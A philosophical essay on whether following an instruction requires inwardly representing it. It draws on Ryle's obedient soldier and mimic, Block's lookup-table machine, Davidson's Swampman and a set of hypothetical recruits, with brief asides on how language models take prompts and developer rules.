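# Must a system represent an instruction in order to follow it?

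## Ryle's soldier and mimic

A person can do what an instruction requires without following it. He may do it by accident, from habit, or for reasons of his own. Philosophers of mind disagree about what more is needed for such behaviour to count as following. One natural proposal is that the person must have an inner record of the instruction, and that this record must guide what he does. Gilbert Ryle argued against proposals of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Two of his examples bear on the question, a soldier who fixes his bayonet and a mimic who copies another man's way of talking (first edition, chapter 5, section 4, pp. 144–146).

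A sergeant gives the order to fix bayonets, and a soldier fixes his. Ryle points out that the soldier's movements may be exactly those of someone who fixes his bayonet for another purpose, so "obediently" does not name a special way of using the muscles. The obedient soldier fixes his bayonet "with, in some sense, the thought" that this is what the sergeant told him to do. Ryle means that the soldier would not have fixed it if the order had been different or if he had misheard it, and that he refers to the order without hesitation if someone asks why he did it. Fixing it obediently does not mean repeating the order under his breath or telling himself to get on with it, since nobody ordered him to do that. If another soldier never hears the order and fixes his bayonet for fun at what happens to be the right moment, it would be false to say that he obeyed, even though he did what the sergeant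 wanted.

The obedient soldier has his mind on his orders and only indirectly on his bayonet. He means to do whatever the sergeant tells him, and is ready to fix the bayonet only if that is the order. Ryle says the action is "executed in inverted commas". Someone who quotes a sentence utters the words as another person's, and would have uttered different words if the original had been different. Likewise, the soldier fixes his bayonet as the thing ordered, and would have done something else if the order had been different. One could write his frame of mind as the conditional "if the sergeant orders X, he does X", where the order supplies X. Anyone who knew the conditional and heard the order could have predicted the act, which is roughly what Ryle means by calling it "conditionally retro-predictable".

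The mimic has the same structure. Ryle grants that he may do nothing except utter some words and shrug. But he produces precisely these words and shrugs as facsimiles of another man's, and if the other man had spoken or shrugged differently, so would he. He need not tell himself or his audience that they are facsimiles. Often he could not describe what he reproduces, because people who are good at showing how someone talks may be poor at saying how he talks. This last remark counts against the idea that the mimic works from a description he could recite. It does not count against an inner record that is not in words, or one that the mimic himself cannot inspect. Ryle does use the word "representing" here, but he uses it of the performance, which represents the original much as a portrait represents its sitter. He posits no state inside the mimic that does the same job. (Nobody has ordered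 the mimic to do anything, either, so his case also makes trouble for anyone who would define obedience by this sort of dependence alone.)

### One act, not two

Throughout the book, Ryle argues against a picture of the mind that he traces mainly to Descartes and calls the official doctrine or, disparagingly, "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". In this picture, every person has two parallel histories, a public one in the body and a private one in the mind, and private events cause public ones. The soldier's obedience would then involve two events, a visible arm movement and a hidden act of attending to the order. The hidden act would cause the movement and make it obedient.

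Ryle's main reply is that attending to what one does is not a second activity. A man who hums while he walks does two things and can stop either while continuing the other, but a reader cannot stop reading and go on attending to his reading. If attention were a separate activity, somebody ought to be able to explain why it never goes on alone. Ryle thinks adverbs offer a better model. People read attentively and drive carefully, and each of these is one operation with a special character. Obeying fits this model well, since there has to be something that one does obediently. *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism* (Jackson, 2019) quotes a remark from Ryle's late papers that he can stand still obediently or disobediently but cannot "just be obeying".

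An order merely to pay attention supports Ryle's view, because nobody can follow it until the context settles what to attend to. Ryle imagines a pupil, a proof-reader and an oculist's patient, each told to read a certain paragraph carefully. A pupil who spotted the misprints but missed the argument would be disobeying, as would a proof-reader who did the reverse. The patient should report only whether the letters look sharp or blurred. The same words make three different instructions, and no single inner act of "heeding" would satisfy all of them.

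Ryle also argues that self-instruction cannot explain what obeying is, because a soldier who gave himself instructions and followed them would just be obeying a second time.

Ryle's point that the soldier performs one act, not two, is a good objection to the silent commentary ("now I must fix my bayonet") that the official doctrine tempts people to posit, but a weaker objection to an inner state that helps produce the one act. A car that climbs a hill makes a single journey, and its engine still helps produce that journey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reads his complaint more broadly, as covering hidden computations as well as hidden thoughts. If a word like "obediently" reported a computation in the brain, then sergeants, who know nothing about such computations, could hardly apply the word as reliably as they do. That seems right about what the word means, but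 it leaves open what has to be true of a soldier for the word to apply to him so regularly, which is the question most later defenders of inner representation have been trying to answer.

### Sugar lumps and migrating birds

Ryle rejects the hidden act, but he also thinks a report of movements alone is incomplete. A pianist may play "Home Sweet Home" for pleasure, for practice, under duress, as a parody of another pianist, or by rote, and a film with sound might not show which. Jackson stresses that Ryle thought it uncommon for such performances to look and sound exactly alike, since behaviour includes posture, tone of voice and what the whole body does over time. But he allows that it can happen, and then the film leaves out something true about the pianist.

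For Ryle, "obediently" or "attentively" says something about what the person would do in other circumstances, but not only that. To find out whether someone noticed what he was reading, we question him soon afterwards. If he cannot give the gist and finds nothing wrong with passages that contradict it, we conclude that he did not notice. But attending is also something people do at a particular time. They start and stop doing it, and it tires them. An officer can order a man to pay attention, but it makes no sense to order him to be likely to do things.

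Ryle wants a kind of statement that both reports an event and supports predictions. Logicians divide statements into categorical ones, about what is the case, and hypothetical ones, about what would be the case if something else were. Ryle calls his in-between kind "mongrel categorical". His first example is the reproach "You would miss the last train", said to someone who has just missed it. The speaker reports the failure and adds that it was to be expected of someone who would also have lacked the right change for the telephone and missed the last post.

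The examples of a sugar lump and a bird make the idea more exact. We report a sugar lump's present state when we call it moist, and say what it would do in water when we call it soluble, even if it never dissolves. When we say that it is dissolving, we do some of both. Similarly, a bird may be flying towards Africa, be a migrant (a bird of a kind that travels with the seasons), or be migrating. A migrating bird that is flying south is doing one thing, not two, but "it is migrating" claims more than "it is flying south", so it can be wrong in more ways. We can also properly explain that the bird is flying south because it is migrating, even though the migrating is not an earlier event that sets off the flight.

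"The soldier is obediently fixing his bayonet" is the same kind of statement. Fixing the bayonet corresponds to flying south, and fixing it obediently corresponds to migrating. The order explains the movement without a hidden act between them.

This solves one problem but, as Ryle acknowledges, leaves another. The description fits the bird and the sugar lump as well as the soldier, since each of them also does one of several things it would do under different conditions. Yet the soldier applies his mind to what he is doing, and Ryle assumes the bird does not. Ryle grants that the soldier acts on purpose but says this doesn't help, because the difference between acting on purpose and merely going through the movements is what needs explaining. He offers "at least a minimal part of the answer", which is that the soldier has learned something and the bird has not. Someone who believes in inner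 representation would instead explain the difference by what the soldier has taken in from the sergeant and now uses.

### Ryle and behaviourism

Textbooks commonly class Ryle as a behaviourist, someone for whom statements about the mind translate into statements about what people do and would do. The standard objection is that the list of would-do statements never ends, and that filling in the conditions means mentioning the person's beliefs and wishes again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article rejects this reading because Ryle never offered such translations; for him, a sentence about someone's belief works more like a ticket that entitles its holder to draw inferences. *Reinterpreting Ryle* (Park 1994) traces the behaviourist reading through David Armstrong, J. J. C. Smart and Jerry Fodor, and sets against it Ryle's own denials and his declared aim of rectifying the "logical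 geography" of what people already know about minds. Park calls him an "ontological agnostic", someone who takes no stand on what minds are made of. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place 1999) keeps the old label but changes its sense, so the dispute is partly over the word "behaviourist". Place argues that Ryle was a behaviourist about language, who held that ordinary psychological words serve mainly to describe and explain what people publicly say and do, and observes that Ryle expected readers to call him a behaviourist and saw no harm in it. On any of these readings, the soldier passage is hard to reconcile with the textbook version, since Ryle credits the man with a thought about his order, and the conditionals he offers concern hearing orders and obeying a sergeant, not arm movements. Elsewhere in the book Ryle allows that people can think silently in words that nobody else hears, but he denies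 that obedience consists in an episode of that sort.

### Orders, rules and the rival answers

An instruction is anything that tells someone what to do. An order is an instruction that one party addresses to another on a particular occasion, as the sergeant does, while a rule covers an open range of cases, like the rule that drivers keep to the left. To conform to an instruction is to behave as it requires, whatever the cause, so the man who fixes his bayonet for fun conforms. To follow an instruction is to conform, or try to conform, in response to it, and the competing accounts disagree about what makes behaviour a response to an instruction. Trying counts because a soldier who fumbles the catch and drops his bayonet is still following the order, though badly.

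A system represents something when it has an inner state that stands for that thing and can be wrong about it, and when it uses that state because of what the state stands for. Sunburn varies with the sun but does not represent it, because a burn cannot be wrong about the sun and the body does not use it as information about the sun. A sentry's belief that the gate is shut is a representation, because it is about the gate, it can be false, and he relies on it in deciding whether to stay at his post or go to check.

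Orders are easier to study than rules because an order is an event. A sergeant who wonders whether his men are listening can shout a different order at the next drill and watch what they do. With a rule, there is no such event to vary. A driver on an empty road keeps left with nobody telling him to, and people can act on rules that no one has ever put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ryle on this point: "There were reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz." The soldier is subject to both the order to fix bayonets and the standing rule that soldiers do what their sergeant orders. The conditional with a blank in it describes his grasp of the rule.

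AI systems now raise the question in practice, because language models receive both kinds of instruction. A user's prompt resembles an order, while a developer's document on how the model should behave in general resembles a body of rules, which the developer tries to instil by training. A model that replies in French may be responding to a request for French, or just to the fact that the rest of the prompt is in French. A prompt written in French that asks for a reply in German would help distinguish the two. Ryle touched on machines once, in a jibe that Jackson quotes. He said that Descartes, by placing the mark of intelligence in hidden causes, had made himself unable to tell "a man and a Robot" apart. Ryle advised looking instead at the criteria people actually use to tell intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour. He was not considering machines whose inner states researchers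 can record and alter while the machines are working.

There are four main accounts of what it takes to follow an instruction. The simplest requires only that behaviour match the instruction, so the man who fixed his bayonet for fun followed the order as well as anyone. A stricter account requires the behaviour to depend on the instruction, so that a different instruction would have led to different behaviour to match. Defenders of representation require an inner state that stands for the instruction and helps bring about the behaviour. The last account requires the agent to be answerable to the instruction as a standard, so that departing from it would be a mistake and not just a different action.

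## From matching an order to depending on it

Someone who thinks matching is enough could accept that the man who fixed his bayonet for fun followed the order. The sergeant wanted fixed bayonets and got them, and the army may not care what went on in each man's head. The matching account would also be easy to apply, because a film of the parade would show who had followed which orders.

But the film would give too many answers. Suppose two sergeants at opposite ends of a parade ground order their squads to fix bayonets at the same moment. Every soldier's movement matches both orders, yet each man obeys only his own sergeant. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, puts the problem generally. Whenever someone does A, the action conforms to every rule of the form "do A if C", where C can be anything that is true at the time. A soldier who fixes his bayonet at five past ten on a wet Tuesday conforms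 to the rule of fixing it when the sergeant says so, but also to rules about Tuesdays, wet weather and five past ten. Philosophers say that his behaviour underdetermines the rule, meaning that it fits many rules and does not settle which of them he followed. Watching him for another week might eliminate the rule about Tuesdays, but infinitely many others would survive, including odd ones that differ from the sensible rule only in cases nobody has tried yet. (Saul Kripke's "quus", which agrees with "plus" for small numbers and gives 5 for all others, is the best-known example.)

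People cite rules to explain what someone does, and a rule can match behaviour without explaining it. This is a problem for a defender of matching, who might reply that the soldier follows all these rules at once. Yamada's Oscar changes his email password every three months because his employer requires it. If his neighbour happens to mow the lawn on the same days, Oscar also conforms to a rule of changing his password when his neighbour mows, but that rule doesn't explain why he changes it. Similarly, nobody follows the rule "sweat when hot", although everybody conforms to it. People can also follow a rule without conforming to it. For example, a woman who means to take a pill every six hours may take one every five because her watch runs fast.

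Ryle gave his own examples of good performance without understanding. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, base their reading of him on a passage about a clock and a circus seal. The clock keeps good time and the seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we call only the people responsible for their performances intelligent. Ryle's explanation is that an intelligent agent applies standards and does not merely satisfy them, so he is ready to notice and correct his lapses. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle also describes a parrot that makes the same remark as a witty man in the same situation but has no sense of humour.

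The parrot is like the man who fixes his bayonet for fun, since its remark fits the occasion by luck. The seal is a harder case because it performs on its trainer's signal and would do a different trick on a different signal. Its trick is therefore connected to the signal, so it must lack something else if it isn't following an order.

Ryle says we find out whether a soldier's bull's eye was lucky by looking at his other shots, including ones he takes after the wind picks up or the target moves. A defender of matching could similarly require behavior to match the order on every actual or possible occasion, instead of on just one.

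### Block's lookup table

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would meet even this demand. He was asking what it takes to be intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, and he started from the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Block worried that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. So Block dropped the judge and offered his opponents a better definition of conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" so that the definition would cover paralysed people and intelligent people who choose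 to act stupid.

English has a finite number of words, so there is a finite number of conversations that two people could type in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who write down every such conversation in which one party always talks sense. They might keep that party's replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always replies sensibly, and would have done so if the judge had typed something else, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

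Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He names Ryle as an opponent, because Ryle wrote that when we judge a performance intelligent we are inquiring into capacities, skills and habits, not causes.

Block argues that a being could be intelligent even if its eyes worked like a film camera that took coarse black-and-white dot pictures. Such a being could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list them all. In the same way, a robot recruit could carry a list of everything a sergeant might shout during an hour's drill, with the right movement beside each entry.

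One objection Block answers is that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. He replies that if programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is its own however hard its parents worked on it. But if the table machine makes a good pun, a programmer thought of that exact pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies. The person at the other end of the radio hears the question before answering it, while the table's programmers never hear the judge. In the case of the robot recruit, the sergeant's shout selects an entry, but someone else worked out beforehand what such a shout would require.

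Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what happens inside. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's answer against the first. His chess is brilliant, but nobody who learned his method would think it showed any talent for chess, and they would not need a new meaning for the word "talent" to say so. Block's argument excludes only one kind of process, so he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but thought by very different mechanisms.

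The most common objection to Block's machine is that it would be too big. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains about a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were saying what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

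Stuart Shieber took up the question of what is physically possible. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) starts from the time it takes to send information and from how much of it a region of space can hold. His own summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the result: such a machine could pass a test of a few seconds at most, which he thinks is no Turing Test at all. In a shorter article, Shieber argues that the Turing Test can itself reveal the extra conditions that its critics want to add. None of this refutes Block's point about the concept, but it matters a great deal to a sergeant. If a recruit copes with an hour of orders that nobody rehearsed with him, the sergeant can be sure that he is not working from a complete list. (Block also suggests a smaller machine, with an 850-word vocabulary and a bag of conversational tricks,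 that might do as well as a bored human. Shieber's limit does not obviously apply to it, since it no longer relies on memory alone.)

Daniel Dennett proposed to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because the definition sets a condition on internal processing.

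Block's argument counts against the idea that a perfect record, however long, shows that the recruit himself understood anything, since the understanding may have belonged entirely to whoever wrote the list. The argument does not address whether a thing must be intelligent to follow an order.

### Three recruits

Ryle's own condition is that a different order would have led to a different act. This doesn't require a perfect record. It also distinguishes the two squads on the parade ground, because if only one sergeant had shouted "About turn", only his squad would have turned. It excludes the rule about Tuesdays too, since a sergeant can change his order while it is still Tuesday.

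To test whether someone's behavior depends on a standing rule, we can vary the rule. If Oscar's employer announced that passwords now last six months, and Oscar had been following the old rule because the company made it, he would probably start following the new one. Sweating depends on heat, so a new rule about sweating would not change it. Yamada also counts some habits as rule-following, such as Donna's habit of emptying her change into a jar whenever she is near it. But if nobody told Donna to do this, there is no instruction to vary, and she isn't following one.

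A simple measure makes the idea of dependence more concrete. It is only an illustration, and Ryle proposed nothing like it. Take how often a recruit does X when the sergeant orders X, and subtract how often he does X when the sergeant orders something else:

dependence = (rate of X after an order to do X) − (rate of X after any other order)

A score of 100% means that a recruit always does X when told to and never does it when told to do something else. A score of zero means that the order makes no difference to whether he does X. A recruit who regularly did the opposite of what he was told would score below zero, because his behaviour would depend on the order but not match it.

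Three recruits, Atkins, Baker and Cole, each hear five drill commands equally often: fix bayonets, slope arms, present arms, about turn and stand at ease. Every trial starts with the recruit at attention and his bayonet in its scabbard. A recruit's score for a command is how often he carries it out when ordered to, minus how often he does the same thing when ordered to do something else. Atkins fixes his bayonet whatever the sergeant shouts, so his score for fixing bayonets is 100% minus 100%, or zero. He never carries out the other four commands, so his score for each of them is also zero. If the sergeant only ever shouted "Fix bayonets", Atkins would appear to obey every order, and the sergeant would have no rate from other orders to subtract.

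Baker and Cole both do what each command requires and nothing else, so they score 100% on all five. The sergeant then combines each command with three delays ("when I reach three", "at the second whistle" and "after the man on your left has done it"), which makes fifteen new orders and twenty in all. Cole follows all of them correctly. Baker acts as soon as he hears the familiar words, so he fixes his bayonet while the sergeant is still saying "one", and he scores zero on the fifteen new orders. His scores on the old orders fall too. For example, he now fixes his bayonet immediately after three of the nineteen other orders, or 16% of them, which reduces his score from 100% to 84%.

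| Recruit | Average over the five drilled commands | Average over all twenty orders |
|---|---|---|
| Atkins | 0% | 0% |
| Baker | 100% | 21% |
| Cole | 100% | 100% |

The measure is limited because it gives rates over many trials, while Ryle's condition is about what a soldier would have done on one occasion. Cole might score 100% all week and then, on Friday, fix his bayonet in a daydream at the moment the order came. His record makes it likely that he obeyed on Friday, but doesn't guarantee it. The score also doesn't distinguish a recruit who is listening to the sergeant from one who is copying the next man, who is listening to the sergeant.

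### How wide a range of orders?

Baker's score depends on which orders the sergeant includes, so a defender of dependence has to say which ones count. The number of situations is a poor guide. Yamada points out that a sugar cube would dissolve in a glass of water in Los Angeles, New York, Bucharest, Shanghai and so on without end. It therefore has infinitely many dispositions to conform to the rule "if you are thrown into a glass of water, dissolve", yet it does not follow the rule. Yamada uses the example to show that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions, but it also shows that having so many can mean little, because the sugar does the same thing in every case.

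Ryle would have called solubility a single-track disposition, one that shows itself in more or less the same way every time. Other dispositions show themselves in indefinitely many ways. He mentions the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, whose particular kind of pride Jane Austen could convey only by showing what the character did, said and felt in many different situations. Obedience is more like this pride than like solubility, because an obedient soldier may fix a bayonet, turn round or stand still, depending on what the sergeant wants.

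So the range should include orders that require different things. A voice-operated light switch that responds to "on" and "off" already meets this condition and scores 100% on both, so it passes the test as well as Baker did on his five commands. An engineer could add "dim", "red" and "off in ten minutes", and the switch would look more like Cole. But dependence gives us no reason to pick any point in this series as the one where the switch starts to follow orders.

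Descartes would have asked for a much wider range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes his argument that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, while a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough parts to act in all the circumstances of life as reason makes us act. This is too demanding as a test of obedience, because a recruit who doesn't know how to cook dinner can still obey an order to fix his bayonet.

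People are also limited in which rules they can follow. Yamada says that no one could follow a rule to emit electromagnetic waves from their fingertips at a frequency set by the pitch of a sound, or add two numbers whose numerals, in small type, stretched the length of the Great Wall of China. Yamada accepts that we can follow the rule for addition in some cases and not in others, but denies that this means we don't understand it.

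A better way to choose the range of orders is to start from the original order and change its parts. To find out whether Cole understands "fix bayonets when I reach three", the sergeant should try "slope arms when I reach three" and "fix bayonets when I reach four". Orders in Greek would not help. By this standard, Cole follows the order to wait, but Baker does not. Baker arguably still obeyed the plain command, since he fixed his bayonet when told to and not otherwise. But he treats "fix bayonets" as a single signal, as a dog might, so he obeys to a lesser degree than Cole. Following an order may well be a matter of degree, at least in how far the behaviour depends on the order.

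### Obeying with the enemy in sight

Some soldiers seem to obey an order even though their behaviour does not depend on it. Imagine that the enemy is close and the sergeant shouts "Fix bayonets". A private fixes his bayonet because of the order. Even without it, he would have done so a second later, because he could see the enemy coming.

Ryle's wording handles this version of the case because it is about what the soldier would have done if the order had been different, not if there had been no order. If the sergeant had shouted "Leave your bayonets off", this private would have left his off. His behaviour therefore depended on what the order was, even though he would have fixed his bayonet without one.

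The private might be so frightened that he would have fixed his bayonet whatever the sergeant said. His score for this occasion would then be zero, like Atkins's. But it seems possible that he did obey. He heard the order, took it as an order and acted on it, and his fear would have taken over only if he couldn't bear to carry out the order. Such cases are a problem for any account that explains why something happened in terms of what would have happened otherwise. For example, a marksman who shoots a target dead has killed him, even if a second marksman would have done so had the first missed.

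Ryle distinguishes the soldier who fixes his bayonet "in compliance with a command" from the one who fixes it "in order to fight", but he does not discuss a soldier with both reasons. Block notes elsewhere that the same motions may be a throw if one mental cause produces them and a dance to get the ants off if another does. Block's two descriptions are alternatives, but both of Ryle's can be true of a single movement, since a soldier may fix his bayonet both to obey his sergeant and to get ready to defend himself.

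The condition still fails if we ignore the enemy and ask whether the private would have done as he was told on a quiet parade ground. It now counts him as obedient, but it also counts a second private who is just as obedient on parade. Today this second man was too frightened to take in the order, and he fixed his bayonet purely out of fear. The two men are equally ready to obey in general, and neither would have acted differently today if the order had been different. They differ in whether the order led them to fix their bayonets.

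There will often be some evidence of that. The first private may have moved on the sergeant's last word and be able to repeat the order afterwards, while the second is unaware that there was one. Someone who thinks that following an order requires depending on it can treat these as signs that the order made a difference to some detail, such as the timing. But the first private might happen to fix his bayonet at exactly the moment when fear alone would have made him do it, and he would still have obeyed. Dependence is good evidence that someone is following an order, and in ordinary cases it may be the best evidence, but it does not seem to be strictly necessary.

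### Drill and learning

The switch and the seal raise the opposite problem, since they do depend on the signals they receive. Ryle could reply with his point that the soldier has learned something. A new recruit who hears the order doesn't know how or when to carry it out, and he may not even know how to take an order. Ryle doesn't count everything people acquire as learning. Someone who always says "Tweedledee" on hearing "Tweedledum" has picked up a trick, but we would hardly say he has learned it.

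Ryle divides teaching into drill and training. In drill, the pupil repeats an action until it is automatic, as when a recruit learns to slope arms. Training includes a good deal of drill, but it also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment, which a soldier needs to read a map. A trained person is ready for "variable calls within certain ranges". As Bäckström and Gustafsson report, Ryle says that a child who can only recite the multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely started to learn them. The child should also be able to answer questions out of order and work out how many toes there are in a room with six people. Baker is like the child who can only recite the tables, while Cole is like a child who can also use them.

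This seems right about Baker, but it fits Ryle's own example poorly. Fixing bayonets is a drill movement that sergeants practise with their men so that nobody has to think about it. If drill and learning were simply opposites, the prompt response of the best-drilled soldier would least deserve to be called obedience.

Bäckström and Gustafsson supply most of a reply. Ryle held that people can use automatic movements to carry out tasks that are not automatic, and that a performance can be effortless and still show judgment. His example is an expert tennis player who doesn't stop to reflect but applies what he has learned to each new ball. Similarly, a soldier may fix his bayonet with automatic movements while staying alert to the order. He will not fix it if the shout was meant for the next squad or if the sergeant was reading aloud from the drill manual, whereas a merely drilled recruit would.

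Bäckström and Gustafsson also warn against treating learning as an extra ingredient. In their view, Ryle rejects every attempt to build intelligent action out of unintelligent behaviour plus something else. Skill differs from mere habit in category, or form, and full learning gives the pupil a new kind of agency, not just more complicated behaviour. If they are right, adding "and he has learned it" to the dependence condition would be a misreading of Ryle.

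This is a plausible reading of Ryle. But to find out whether the seal or the switch has this kind of agency, we have to look for the abilities that Ryle says go with it, such as correcting one's own mistakes and dealing with new cases. A history of learning alone is not enough. An engineer could build a switch that gradually adjusts to its owner's accent. Its behaviour would have improved through experience, but it would still have only two responses. Learning seems to matter because of the abilities it usually gives people.

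### A soldier with no past

Saying that someone has learned something also makes a claim about his past, however, and we can imagine a soldier who has the abilities without the past. The best-known example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987. Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys his own body nearby, while the tree's matter, by coincidence, rearranges itself into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, or mean anything by its words, because it had not learned them in a way that would give them meaning.

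Suppose the lightning copies Cole instead, and the copy walks onto the parade ground. The sergeant shouts "Fix bayonets when I reach three", and the copy waits and fixes his bayonet on three. He would get all twenty orders right. He would notice if he fumbled the catch, and he could show a new recruit how to do it. But he has never had a lesson. If obeying requires having learned, the copy did not obey, even though Cole would have obeyed by making the same movement with his brain in the same state.

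Many people find this hard to believe. The sergeant would have no complaint about the copy, and learning about the lightning the next morning would give him no reason to drill the copy differently. Block's discussion also gives some support to this doubt. He says that his table machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would be just as simple. He does not discuss an accidental duplicate of a person. But if simple processing makes a thing unintelligent whatever its origin, it is natural to expect that rich processing could make a thing intelligent even if it arose by accident.

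A follower of Ryle could drop the requirement of a past and keep most of his account. Ryle writes that someone who acts intelligently "is still learning", and that each performance changes later ones. The copy meets this description from the start, since he will do better tomorrow if the sergeant corrects him today. Ryle used learning mainly to distinguish the soldier from migrating birds and dissolving sugar, and openness to correction distinguishes them fairly well. Real soldiers get this openness from earlier lessons, so in practice it is reasonable to infer the lessons from the obedience.

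Davidson's argument is harder to dismiss where it concerns meaning. The copy has never seen a bayonet or heard the word, so it is fair to ask what connects the sound "bayonet" with bayonets rather than with something else he has never seen. If nothing does, he did not understand the order, however well he carried it out. A defender can say that the copy's brain already links the sound with the right shape and movements. Davidson would reply that the link is a coincidence. But the link would not stay coincidental for long, because after a morning's drill the copy would have handled a real bayonet many times, on the orders of a sergeant who corrected his mistakes.

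## Doing what was ordered for another reason

A fourth recruit, Dunn, stands in the line on Cole's right. Dunn knows no English, so he doesn't understand the sergeant's commands. He doesn't want to stand out, so he watches Cole and does whatever Cole does. Cole carries out all twenty orders correctly, and Dunn does the same a fraction of a second later. If the sergeant had shouted something else, Cole would have done something else, and so would Dunn. Dunn therefore scores 100% for dependence on every order. But it would be odd to say that he obeyed any of them, since he has no idea what they were and may not know that they were orders.

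One of the twenty orders, "Fix bayonets after the man on your left has done it", even matches exactly what Dunn does all day. He carries it out in full, including the wait, without knowing anything about it.

The sergeant has two ways to catch Dunn copying Cole. The first is to wait for Cole to make mistakes. If Cole has an off day and gets 20 orders out of 200 wrong, Dunn will get the same 20 wrong in the same way. A recruit who listened for himself and was just as careless would also make about 20 mistakes, but only about two of them would fall on the same orders as Cole's by chance. Recruits can also make the same mistake because a passing lorry drowned out the order, so a better test is to ask Cole privately to present arms when the order is to slope them. Dunn will then present arms too. The second way is to send Cole to the cookhouse. If nobody else is in view, Dunn will stand at attention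 through every order and score zero.

These tests show that the orders reach Dunn only through Cole, but this doesn't explain why he isn't obeying, because people can obey orders that reach them only through someone else. On a windy day, a corporal may have to repeat the sergeant's orders for the men at the far end of the line. If the corporal gets an order wrong, these men get it wrong too, and if he goes away, they do nothing. They would fail both of Dunn's tests even though they are obeying the sergeant.

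Dunn could obey by copying Cole if he knew that the sergeant was giving orders, wanted to carry them out, and had noticed that Cole was good at it. He would then be using Cole as an interpreter, and his position would be much like that of the men who listen to the corporal. If someone told him afterwards that Cole had presented arms by mistake, he would agree that he had made a mistake too. If he only wanted to blend in, he would see nothing to correct, because he had set out to do what Cole did and had done it. In both cases Dunn gets his information from Cole and makes the same movements, but only in the first is he trying to carry out the sergeant's order.

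### What "as" adds

If Dunn wants to blend in, he is a mimic, and Ryle's mimic depends on the person he copies just as the soldier depends on his sergeant. We can write Cole's frame of mind as "if the sergeant orders X, he does X" and Dunn's as "if Cole does X, he does X". As long as Cole obeys, X is the same action in both. Ryle goes on to ask what "as" means when we say that someone does a thing as the action ordered, as a facsimile, as practice, or as a game. His appeal to learning may distinguish the soldier from a migrating bird, but not from a mimic, who has also learned what he does.

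Ryle's later discussion of pretending in *The Concept of Mind* (chapter 8, section 5) provides material for a better answer. A perfectly forged signature looks just like a genuine one, but the forger puts all his ingenuity into the likeness, while signing a cheque takes none. Ryle concludes that trying to produce a likeness is part of what copying is. Cole's movements also look like those of every other obedient man in the squad, but he isn't trying to look like them. If Dunn sloped arms while Cole was fixing his bayonet, Dunn would have failed in his aim of copying Cole, even if the order had been to slope arms.

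On this reading, "as" specifies what would count as success for the person acting, without adding a second event beside the movement. This fits Ryle's view that obeying and pretending are both single actions that take a main clause and a subordinate clause to describe. That is how someone can act wisely in following advice to do something unwise, or obey like a good soldier when ordered to do something only a bad soldier would do. But "as" also refers to what the man is trying to do, and a defender of representation will want to know what about him makes him try to do one thing and not the other.

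### The actor, the impressionist and the spy

An actor playing an obedient soldier suggests that someone can represent an order and act on it without obeying it. If so, a representation of the order wasn't all that Dunn lacked. Ryle says that a man who pretends to be cross must be using his knowledge of what it is to be cross. The actor must likewise use his knowledge of what it is to obey. He hears "Fix bayonets", understands it, and does what an obedient soldier would do. If the actor playing the sergeant forgets his lines and shouts "Slope arms", a quick-witted performer will slope arms. His action depends on the order and he represents it, but he isn't obeying the man who shouted it. He may well be obeying the director.

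Someone could object that there is no real order on the stage, so there is nothing to obey or disobey. That seems fair, so the example needs a real sergeant. Evans is another recruit, who speaks English and does impressions of Cole to amuse his friends. His favourite trick is to move in perfect time with him. He would be late if he waited to see what Cole did, so he listens to the order, works out what Cole is about to do, and does it at the same moment. Evans represents the order accurately, and his representation helps to produce his movement. But he uses the order only to predict Cole. If he heard that Cole had decided to ignore the next order to slope arms, then at the shout of "Slope arms" he would stand perfectly still. So even a representation that helps to cause the right behaviour isn't enough for following an order. (A similar doubt arises about language models, which developers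 train partly by having them imitate what people have written.)

Michael Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) distinguishes forecasts from commands. A weatherman who says it will rain doesn't change the reasons for and against having a picnic, since fresh air is still good and getting wet is still bad. He only gives his listeners a reason to believe that they would get wet today. But a command from someone with authority can create an obligation that was not there before. Evans treats the sergeant's order as a forecast about Cole.

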